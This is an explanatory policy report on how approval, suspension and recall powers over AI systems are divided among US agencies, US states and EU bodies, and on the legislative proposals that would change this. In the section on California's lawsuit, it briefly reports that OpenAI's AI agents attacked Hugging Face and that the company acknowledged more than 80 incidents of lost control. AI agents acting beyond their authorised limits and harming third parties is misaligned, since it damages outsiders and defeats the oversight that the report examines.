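# Who can suspend a deployed AI system when approval and emergency powers belong to different agencies

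## Approval, suspension and recall as separate legal powers

Governments control risky products and services through several separate legal powers. Approval power is the authority to permit something before anyone uses it, and to set conditions on its use. Suspension power is the authority to temporarily halt something already permitted or in use. Often one agency holds both. Under divided authority, different agencies hold them, which can affect how fast a government stops a dangerous system, how often it stops the right one, and how easily it can undo a mistake. Regulators of drugs, vehicles and electricity have long dealt with this problem, which now also arises for AI systems.

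In a hypothetical case, several million people check their medicine doses with an AI service that holds a permit from a health regulator. On a Friday afternoon, staff at a cybersecurity agency find evidence that outsiders can alter the doses the service displays. Their agency did not issue the permit, and Section 558 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code bars a federal agency from imposing a sanction outside the jurisdiction that the law has delegated to it. The staff must either find a power that Congress gave their own agency or ask the health regulator to act, which it may not be able to do before Monday.

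### What each power requires

An applicant for approval normally supplies the evidence and bears the burden of waiting, because the product stays off the market until the agency finishes its proceedings. The agency must finish within a reasonable time. An applicant who is denied approval can usually appeal, first inside the agency and then in court.

A stop reverses these positions, because the owner now has something to lose. *The misuse of summary suspension* (Rosen, 2016), an article for the Massachusetts bar, describes a professional license as a property right that nobody can take away without due process. Before an agency begins proceedings for an ordinary suspension, section 558 requires it to give the license holder written notice of the facts that may justify the suspension and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The same minimum applies to revocation, the permanent withdrawal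 of a license, though revocation usually takes more procedure in practice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Emergency Action* rule for the state's human services department ties immediate suspension to revocation or some other final action. The department's head can suspend a license at once, but only while proceedings for that final action go ahead, and those proceedings must start and finish promptly.

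An immediate suspension is one kind of emergency order, which takes effect before any hearing because the danger is urgent. Some statutes call the required finding an "imminent hazard." Section 558 allows for such orders by waiving advance notice when public health, interest or safety requires it, or when the license holder acted willfully. An emergency order can rest on less evidence than a revocation, but officials generally have to state a reason. In Illinois, the order itself must contain the emergency finding. A Wisconsin rule for professional licenses allows immediate suspension only in circumstances that "imperatively" require emergency action.

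In *Barry v. Barchi*, a case about a racehorse trainer, the US Supreme Court considered an expert's word enough evidence for an interim suspension, "although untested and not beyond error." *Opinion No. OAG 26-87* (1987), issued by an attorney general, quotes the passage. The Court had already held in *Dixon v. Love* (1977) that Illinois could revoke a truck driver's license without a prior hearing. It used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the license holder's interest, the risk of error (and how much extra procedure would reduce it), and the government's interest. *Dixon* is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because Illinois was counting entries on a driving record, which leaves little to dispute, whereas experts may disagree widely about whether an AI system is dangerous.

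An emergency order takes effect before the hearing, and the permitted delay varies widely. Massachusetts boards that suspend a doctor or dentist must hold a hearing within seven days, according to Rosen, who adds that the hearing officer may never have handled such a case and may not know which standard of proof applies. Under the Code of the District of Columbia, the holder of a suspended license has five business days to request a hearing, which must then be held within five business days. Texas allows more time for emergency medical services under Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 773.062. A judge from a separate state office hears the case between 10 and 30 days after the request, makes findings of fact, and proposes that the health department continue, modify or rescind the suspension. The department still decides whether the service may operate again, but only after the judge has reviewed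 the facts. Appeals to the courts can follow. A company that sells a fast-moving product may suffer most of the harm from a month offline before anyone rules on whether the suspension was justified.

A stop can also be partial. The Wisconsin rule covers "limitation" of a license as well as suspension. For an AI system, a limitation could mean fewer users or a disabled capability. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, developers would have to maintain abilities that include throttling as well as suspension and full shutdown, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

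Recall is a different power because it applies to products that have already left the maker's hands. It means removing or repairing them, either voluntarily or by government order. The evidence usually concerns a defect in the product rather than the conduct of a license holder. A maker facing a compulsory recall can normally contest the alleged defect and appeal, although many recalls never reach that stage because the maker acts first. The EU's AI Act adapts the term to software. Its definition, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* page, includes taking an AI system out of service or disabling its use once deployers (the organizations that use it) have it. The Act uses a separate term, "withdrawal," for keeping a system still in the supply chain off the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* sets out.

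### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one body can both approve and suspend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the use of radioactive materials and can modify, suspend or revoke those licenses. It normally gives written warning first, unless safety requires otherwise. Staff considering a suspension can consult the colleagues who reviewed the application.

Under divided authority, one body approves a system and another can suspend it. The dose-checking service would be an example if Congress had given the cybersecurity agency its own power to halt the service. The law then has to specify who decides whether to restart it. The cybersecurity agency may have to judge medical questions it knows little about if it makes that decision, whereas the health regulator could lift the suspension on Monday morning without understanding the attack.

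With linked permits, an operator needs a permit from each of two agencies, and losing one automatically suspends the other. California's robotaxi rules come close to this. An operator needs permits from both the state's motor vehicle department and its utilities commission, and the commission's permit depends on the department's. Linking permits saves the time that a separate decision would take, but if one agency suspends its permit by mistake, the other permit is suspended just as quickly.

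Finally, a body may be able to stop something that nobody had to approve. In the United States, this is true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models from the developer Anthropic offline. So for frontier models, the division is mainly between the bodies that test them, prominently the National Security Agency, and the bodies that can order them withdrawn.

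Some observers think this description is already out of date. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026), Adam Conner argued that the administration in effect now sets the standards for new models and decides when companies may release them. Conner's evidence includes OpenAI's decision in June to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders could not easily settle the matter by reading the rules.

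A strong enough power to stop an AI system can work like a power to approve it. A developer that skips the testing breaks no licensing law, but industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). A company that has seen a competitor's models taken offline will probably ask before it launches. However, the power to stop lacks the procedural protections of licensing. The notice rule in section 558 protects license holders, and a company with no license may not be able to invoke it.

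Congress could change the arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. None of the bills was law in early December 2026.

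### How long a stop takes

Before a dangerous AI system stops, somebody has to detect the problem, the information has to reach a body that can act, that body has to decide, and the operator has to comply. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides a developer's own response to an incident into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. It has no separate stage for passing on information, which makes sense when one company does everything. When two agencies are involved, that stage can take up much of a weekend.

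Return to the dose-checking service, and suppose that three agencies have some claim to stop it. All the numbers here are invented. The fault appears at 3 a.m. on Friday, the cybersecurity agency detects it 12 hours later, and the operator needs 3 hours to comply with any order. In between, each agency needs time to receive the report and make up its mind:

| Agency | Hours until the report arrives | Hours to decide | Total |
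|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity agency | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Consumer protection agency | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Health regulator | 20 | 52 | 72 |

If any of the three agencies can act alone, the timing depends on the fastest one. The stop takes 12 + 10 + 3 = 25 hours, and the service goes down at 4 a.m. on Saturday. If all three must agree, the stop has to wait for the slowest agency, even though they work in parallel. That takes 12 + 72 + 3 = 87 hours, until 6 p.m. on Monday. If any two must agree, the stop takes 45 hours. In the worst case, each agency starts only when the one before it has finished, so their times add up and the service runs until Wednesday morning, 127 hours after the fault appeared.

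In this example, halving the health regulator's deliberation time saves 26 hours if all agencies must agree, but no time if any one may act alone. Faster detection saves time under every rule. The example does not account for how the rules may change agencies' behavior. Officials who know that two other agencies could issue the order might well wait for one of them to do so and take the blame.

### Missed stops and wrongful stops

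Stopping a system quickly helps only if stopping it is the right decision. A missed stop is a failure to halt a dangerous system, as when the health regulator waits until Monday and patients take altered doses over the weekend. A wrongful stop halts a system that is safe enough, or does more harm than it prevents. This would happen if the reported flaw turned out to be harmless and patients without the service had spent the weekend guessing at their doses.

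Officials have to decide whether to stop a system before they know whether it is dangerous. Let *p* be their estimate of the probability that it is, *M* the harm that a stop would prevent if the system is dangerous, and *W* the harm that a stop would cause if it is safe. Stopping does less expected harm than waiting when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a missed stop would be nine times as harmful as a wrongful one, the threshold is 10 percent. An agency that stops systems just at that threshold will halt about nine safe systems for every dangerous one, and each of those decisions may have been sensible on the evidence at the time.

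For a given body of evidence, a rule can only change the threshold for stopping a system. A lower threshold stops more dangerous systems but also more safe ones. Advance notice and a prior hearing tend to prevent wrongful stops but leave more dangerous systems running. Emergency powers tend to do the opposite, as does letting several agencies each act alone. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but a dangerous system keeps running while the evidence is gathered. A prompt hearing after the stop can make wrongful stops shorter, though not rarer.

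### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes that an order to stop an AI system can take effect, which depends on how people get the model. In a draft statute, the policy writer Dean W. Ball distinguishes hosted inference, where a company serves the model through an interface, from open-weights release, where anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produced. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so they can cut off access within hours. Anthropic received the government's directive on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 and announced the same day that its two models were offline, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). With an open-weight model, the developer can take down the download page and a government can forbid further distribution, but copies already on other people's machines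 keep working. Such a model can be reliably stopped only before release, but the voluntary US testing framework exempts American companies' open models, as Ramkumar reported.

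## Which authorities can take a frontier model offline today

In December 2026, two public bodies in the United States and the European Union could take a frontier model offline without first going to court. The US Commerce Department could do so through export controls, and the European Commission through its AI Office. Neither approves models before release. The US agencies that test models cannot take them offline, and the state offices that collect reports of AI accidents leave enforcement to an attorney general, who has to persuade a judge.

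### Federal testing in the United States

Executive Order 14409 spreads the testing of frontier models across several agencies. Under the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly build a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," and their developers may offer the government early access. The Commerce Department, which can take a model offline, is only consulted, through its standards institute. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a draft from May and lists the addition of Commerce to the consultation as one of two notable changes. The other cut the length of the government's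 access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order has no provision for a model that performs alarmingly in the test. If the government and the developer still disagree when the 30 days end, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger is biological might never qualify for it.

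The order's disclaimer of licensing did not stop the Commerce Department from acting in June, because it limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes. The general provisions leave every agency's existing legal powers intact. Under those provisions, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if the government held up a model for longer than 30 days. Developers who stay out of the testing may find it harder to win government contracts, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

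The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, offers a separate and older channel for testing. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) report that the leading developers already gave CAISI their models voluntarily before the June order. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could make such testing compulsory. The most promising of the three statutes they considered, the Defense Production Act, lets the government put its own contracts first, subsidize production and gather information from industry, but none of those powers fits an order to hand over a model for vetting. They proposed instead that CAISI pass worrying results to CISA, which could use a response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others repair their defenses. That would make an attack less damaging but leave the model online.

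Five weeks after that article, the Commerce Department acted against the two Anthropic models under the Export Control Reform Act, which was not among the three statutes. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item now needs an export license. It used one to bar foreign nationals from the models, and the company then shut them down for everyone. The department thus has both a tester and a body that can stop a model, but they are in different bureaus. When the department withdrew the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them but did not define when it would do so, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

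Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the testers' findings reach the people who can act on them. The order gave the agencies until August 1 to finish the test and the voluntary framework, but Spencer Fane noted that the date passed without public confirmation of either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials met the leading developers three days after the deadline but kept the rules private. In September, a group of policy advocates used the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish them. No published rule explains how an alarming result at the NSA would get to the Commerce Department, or how quickly. In August, five senators asked which agencies decide on restrictions and how a company can challenge one.

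Staff shortages may slow the process further. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials by June, according to the Brennan Center, which also doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to fill the gap.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the administration's AI task force and the signatories agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards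 for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments lets the auditor or the government halt a model. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms partly as "police yourselves," which is fair with regard to halting a model. An auditor may still discover a danger that nobody in government knew about, but someone would have to report it to a body with the power to act.

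### State laws and California's suit against OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official the power to order a halt to a frontier model. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The emergency office cannot impose penalties, and only the attorney general can sue under the act, for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

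New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no authority could use it in December 2026. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped that ban and follows California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states therefore divide authority between an office that receives incident reports and another that brings cases.

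An attorney general can also use older and broader laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by about 700 of the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that lasted roughly two and a half days. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights the whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the allegedly unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, restitution, and any profits from the violations.

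Such orders could do more than a fine under SB 53, because a judge who finds a nuisance can tell a company how to end it. But neither Xinhua nor Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions a request to withdraw a particular model. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

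The case also shows how slow this route can be. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A state can ask a court for a temporary order much sooner, but it needs evidence, and OpenAI held much of it in this case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control after disclosing only 27 publicly.

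### The European Union

The EU has written its power to stop a model into law in advance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which developers and other companies build into many different products. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but they must notify it within two weeks if a model crosses the threshold for "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model crosses this threshold if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

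Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, including through access to the source code, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic risk investigation with a formal alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

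Although Article 93 calls it a request, a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion. But Article 93 does not let officials cut off the servers themselves, so a developer that thought a model valuable enough might keep it running and fight the fine.

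Article 93 sets a surprisingly loose standard for what the Commission must find before it acts. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not have this condition, only the general requirement that the step be "necessary and appropriate." A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a recall than for a lesser measure, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

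Article 93 sets no deadline. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. Developers normally get at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent, and they can challenge binding decisions in the EU's courts. Levi and colleagues called the American approach comparatively light-touch. That is true of testing and obligations, but the US is stricter when it stops a model, since the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes.

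Developers have until August 2, 2027, to make models that were already on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act, so the Commission has fewer obligations to enforce against older models for now.

### When a model and a product have different regulators

National authorities in the EU deal with AI systems, the products people use, rather than the general-purpose models inside them. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the rules can order its operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days or less. If the operator does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, though other governments and the Commission can object. Under Article 82, it can also demand action against a system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

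Suppose the dose-checking service ran in Germany on another company's model. The German authority could have the service taken down whether attackers had altered the service's own database or the fault lay in the model. But if the model was at fault, every other product built on it would keep running until the AI Office acted. The German staff might not be able to tell which problem they had, because the model's developer would have the evidence. The Act lets them ask the AI Office to obtain it, which adds another handover between agencies.

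If the same company makes both the model and the service, the AI Office has a market regulator's powers over both. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make that authority exclusive in most cases. It would not change the Article 93 powers over models, but it would postpone the obligations on high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for those obligations. Until the obligations apply, a national authority has fewer rules whose breach could justify suspending a system.

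American law divides authority in a similar way but has no rule for managing the split. The Food and Drug Administration can act against a medical device that contains a frontier model, but it has no general authority over the model. The Commerce Department can make a developer restrict the model, and then every hospital, bank or software company that relies on it may lose access at once. In June, these customers got no notice and had no say, according to Spencer Fane.

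### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, now before Congress, would replace this improvised arrangement with an explicit suspension power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and help with a biological weapon. Because the power covers internal use, it could reach a model that a company is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

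The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone, and it would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger were too imminent. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access. It would also cover modified versions and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

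A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, which the Commerce Department must hold and decide within 30 days of the application. The Secretary bears the burden of proof. The order lapses seven days after the decision unless the Secretary issues a final one, so if the developer applied on the first day, the provisional order would end by day 37. The Secretary must make a full written finding before issuing a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding each time.

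The bill limits court review of a provisional order to constitutional grounds until there is a final order. If the Secretary took a model offline for 45 days and then let the order lapse, a court might never decide whether the evidence had justified it. But the bill restrains repeated use by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order. It also makes the restart decision more predictable than it is now. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, the Secretary must lift it once they are met, and the developer can apply to have it lifted and get an answer within 14 days.

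The bill would still leave review and suspension to different parties. The largest developers would have to hire private verification organizations, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule the advice. Nobody would approve a model before release. The bill would at least create a defined path from the people who examine a model to the person who can stop it, which the June executive order does not publicly provide.

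The emergency power would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export control letter that gave that reason would be unenforceable, but one based on a lesser security concern might be enforceable, so a government that wanted to avoid the bill's procedures would have an incentive to describe the danger that way.

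The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could probably still go ahead.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have overridden state frontier safety laws for three years, while the FRONTIER Act's section on state law has no time limit. In November, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws more protective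 than the federal rules, but no text had appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The rival AI Kill Switch Act would give shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### The powers compared

The table covers powers over frontier models and products built on them. The RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, and the last row describes a bill.

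| Body | Reviews models before release? | Can it order a stop? | Finding required | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, Treasury and CISA (Executive Order 14409) | Yes, if the developer volunteers | No | None | Up to 30 days of access before release | None under the order |
| CAISI | Yes, if the developer volunteers | No | None | No fixed period | None needed |
| White House task force (Accord) | No; companies hire auditors | No | None | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | None needed |
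| Commerce Department (export controls) | Not as a condition of release | Yes, by requiring an export license | Risk to national security or foreign policy | About 90 minutes in June 2026 | Limited; export law excludes ordinary court review |
| California emergency office and attorney general (SB 53) | No | No; the attorney general can seek penalties | Violation of the act | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Ordinary court appeals |
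| New York financial services department and attorney general (RAISE Act) | No | No; the attorney general can seek penalties | Violation of the act | Incident reports in 72 hours | Ordinary court appeals |
| California court, at the attorney general's request | No | Yes, by injunction | Unlawful business practice or public nuisance | Suit against OpenAI came after 118 days | Ordinary court appeals |
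| European Commission and its AI Office | No approval, but can evaluate models | Yes, with fines for refusal | "Necessary and appropriate" | Usually at least 10 working days to respond; less if urgent | EU courts |
| National authorities in the EU | No | Yes, for products but not for general-purpose models | Breach of the Act, or danger to health, safety or rights | Operator has at most 15 working days | National courts |
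| Commerce Secretary (FRONTIER Act, not yet law) | No; private verifiers assess the largest developers | Yes, in whole or in part | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediately on delivery | Agency hearing first; court only after a final order |

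## The body that approves should also be able to suspend

No authority in the United States or the European Union approves frontier models. If Congress passed a licensing law, it would have to decide whether the body that approves a model could also take it offline. The regulators that licensing proposals usually copy can do both. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for instance, certifies aircraft and can suspend or revoke their certificates.

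### The case for a single body

An approver already knows the product. For the dose-checking service, the health regulator has the operator's test results, a description of how the service works and a list of the safeguards the operator promised. The cybersecurity agency has to request all of this on a Friday afternoon from an operator that has a reason to play the problem down. Because an approver collected much of its evidence before the product went on sale, it should miss fewer necessary suspensions and order fewer wrongful ones than another agency deciding at the same speed. It may still be slow, as the health regulator was the slowest of the three agencies in the earlier example.

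The same knowledge helps in deciding whether to restart the service. The regulator can repeat the tests the service passed before release and check that the repair has not broken anything else, such as the doses for children. An agency without those results has to borrow the regulator's staff or trust the operator.

The power to suspend a permit also helps the regulator enforce the permit's conditions. Suppose the health regulator requires the operator to report any security breach within a day. If the regulator can only seek a fine, a profitable operator may decide to report late and pay. If a different agency holds the suspension power, the regulator has to persuade it that a late report justifies a halt, and an agency that deals with emergencies may not be interested until patients are in danger. A regulator that can itself suspend the permit rarely needs to, because the operator knows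 that it could. The regulator can also tighten a condition instead, for example by limiting the service to hospitals.

Finally, a body with both powers would have to answer to the legislature both for disasters it failed to prevent and for useful services it stopped. An agency whose only job is to stop dangerous systems takes the blame for a disaster but little of the blame when patients go without a useful service, so it will tend to stop systems too often. A single body also cannot blame another agency. Under divided authority, the health regulator can complain that nobody warned it in time, and the cybersecurity agency can reply that the regulator should never have issued the permit.

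### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this kind of regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed agencies like the FAA as the template. He wrote that if a model fell short of high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety." A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if it judged the risks unacceptable based on those tests. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

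The word "reversed" covers models already in use, but Amodei did not discuss whether withdrawing a model should require different evidence or a different decision-maker than refusing its release. He also did not name an agency. The tester could be part of the government or one of several private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the testers were private, they would have the detailed knowledge and the government would have the power, which would lose part of the benefit of one body having both.

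Two days after the essay appeared, Amodei's company received the Commerce Department's export control letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the letter "standardless" and doubted that it was what Amodei had in mind. Rozenshtein argued that Congress has to set meaningful standards and define a process if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more specific, proposing that a single, unnamed agency review developers' safety reports and the findings of independent evaluators. Developers would not need a license for each model, but the agency could act if a report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models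 until the developer corrected the violation. In "extreme cases" it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic thus sets a higher bar for withdrawing a model than for holding back the next one, a distinction missing from Amodei's essay. The ban on further releases would also let the agency punish neglect of an existing model without cutting off its users.

Anthropic described the aim as "regulatory authority with teeth," but the framework includes several optional safeguards that would weaken that authority. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy, with a possible exception for imminent catastrophic risks. In those cases, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but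 it would also remove much of the reason for giving both powers to one body. If the agency's experts concluded that a model was dangerous, but the developer and the evaluator disagreed, the agency could not act unless it found a fault in the paperwork or the evaluation.

Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The first point was out of date by September, when Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published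 a text or settled who would test the models.

### Other licensing proposals

Before either company made its proposal, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, in a 2023 framework from Blumenthal's office. The body could audit developers, who would have to test their models before release and keep a program for reporting harmful incidents afterward. The section on licensing does not mention suspension, although a license's continuing conditions would have little force if nobody could revoke it.

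Later bills would assign the work to other agencies. Five senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deployment, with steep penalties for refusal, according to MeriTalk. Developers could not deploy new models until they complied, as the advocacy group ARI explained in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The choice of agency matters to the argument from expertise, because an approver that has to build its technical staff from nothing may know less than another agency.

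The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* recommends letting the auditors who review an AI system block it before release. The auditors could work for the government or for an organization it has accredited, and the developer would have to prove that the system was suitable for release. The institute also wants monitoring after deployment.

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body funded mostly by industry to test AI models before release. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers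 would also work with the body to address critical flaws found after release, but Hassabis did not say who could suspend a model if its developer failed to fix one. The comparison with FINRA suggests that the same body could, since FINRA both admits brokerage firms and can suspend or expel them, subject to review by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

OpenAI's plan from June 2026 comes closest to rejecting the idea that one body should hold the power to both approve and suspend. It would make evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, mandatory before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation ran past a deadline, as Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

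The table compares the proposals that come closest to giving one body both powers. The Senate draft is missing because it is unpublished.

| Proposal | Who reviews or approves | Who could suspend a model in use | Is a suspension treated differently from a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework | Independent licensing body | Not stated in the licensing section | No |
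| Amodei's essay | Third party tests; government decides | Government, agency unnamed | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Evaluators assess; one agency reviews their work | The same agency, possibly only through a court | Yes, for extreme cases only |
| Hassabis's standards body | The standards body | Not stated | No |

### Keeping the file up to date

An approver's knowledge of a model starts to go out of date on the day of release, because the developer may change the model and users may discover abilities that the testers missed. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a certificate based on a single test fails for systems that change between measurements.

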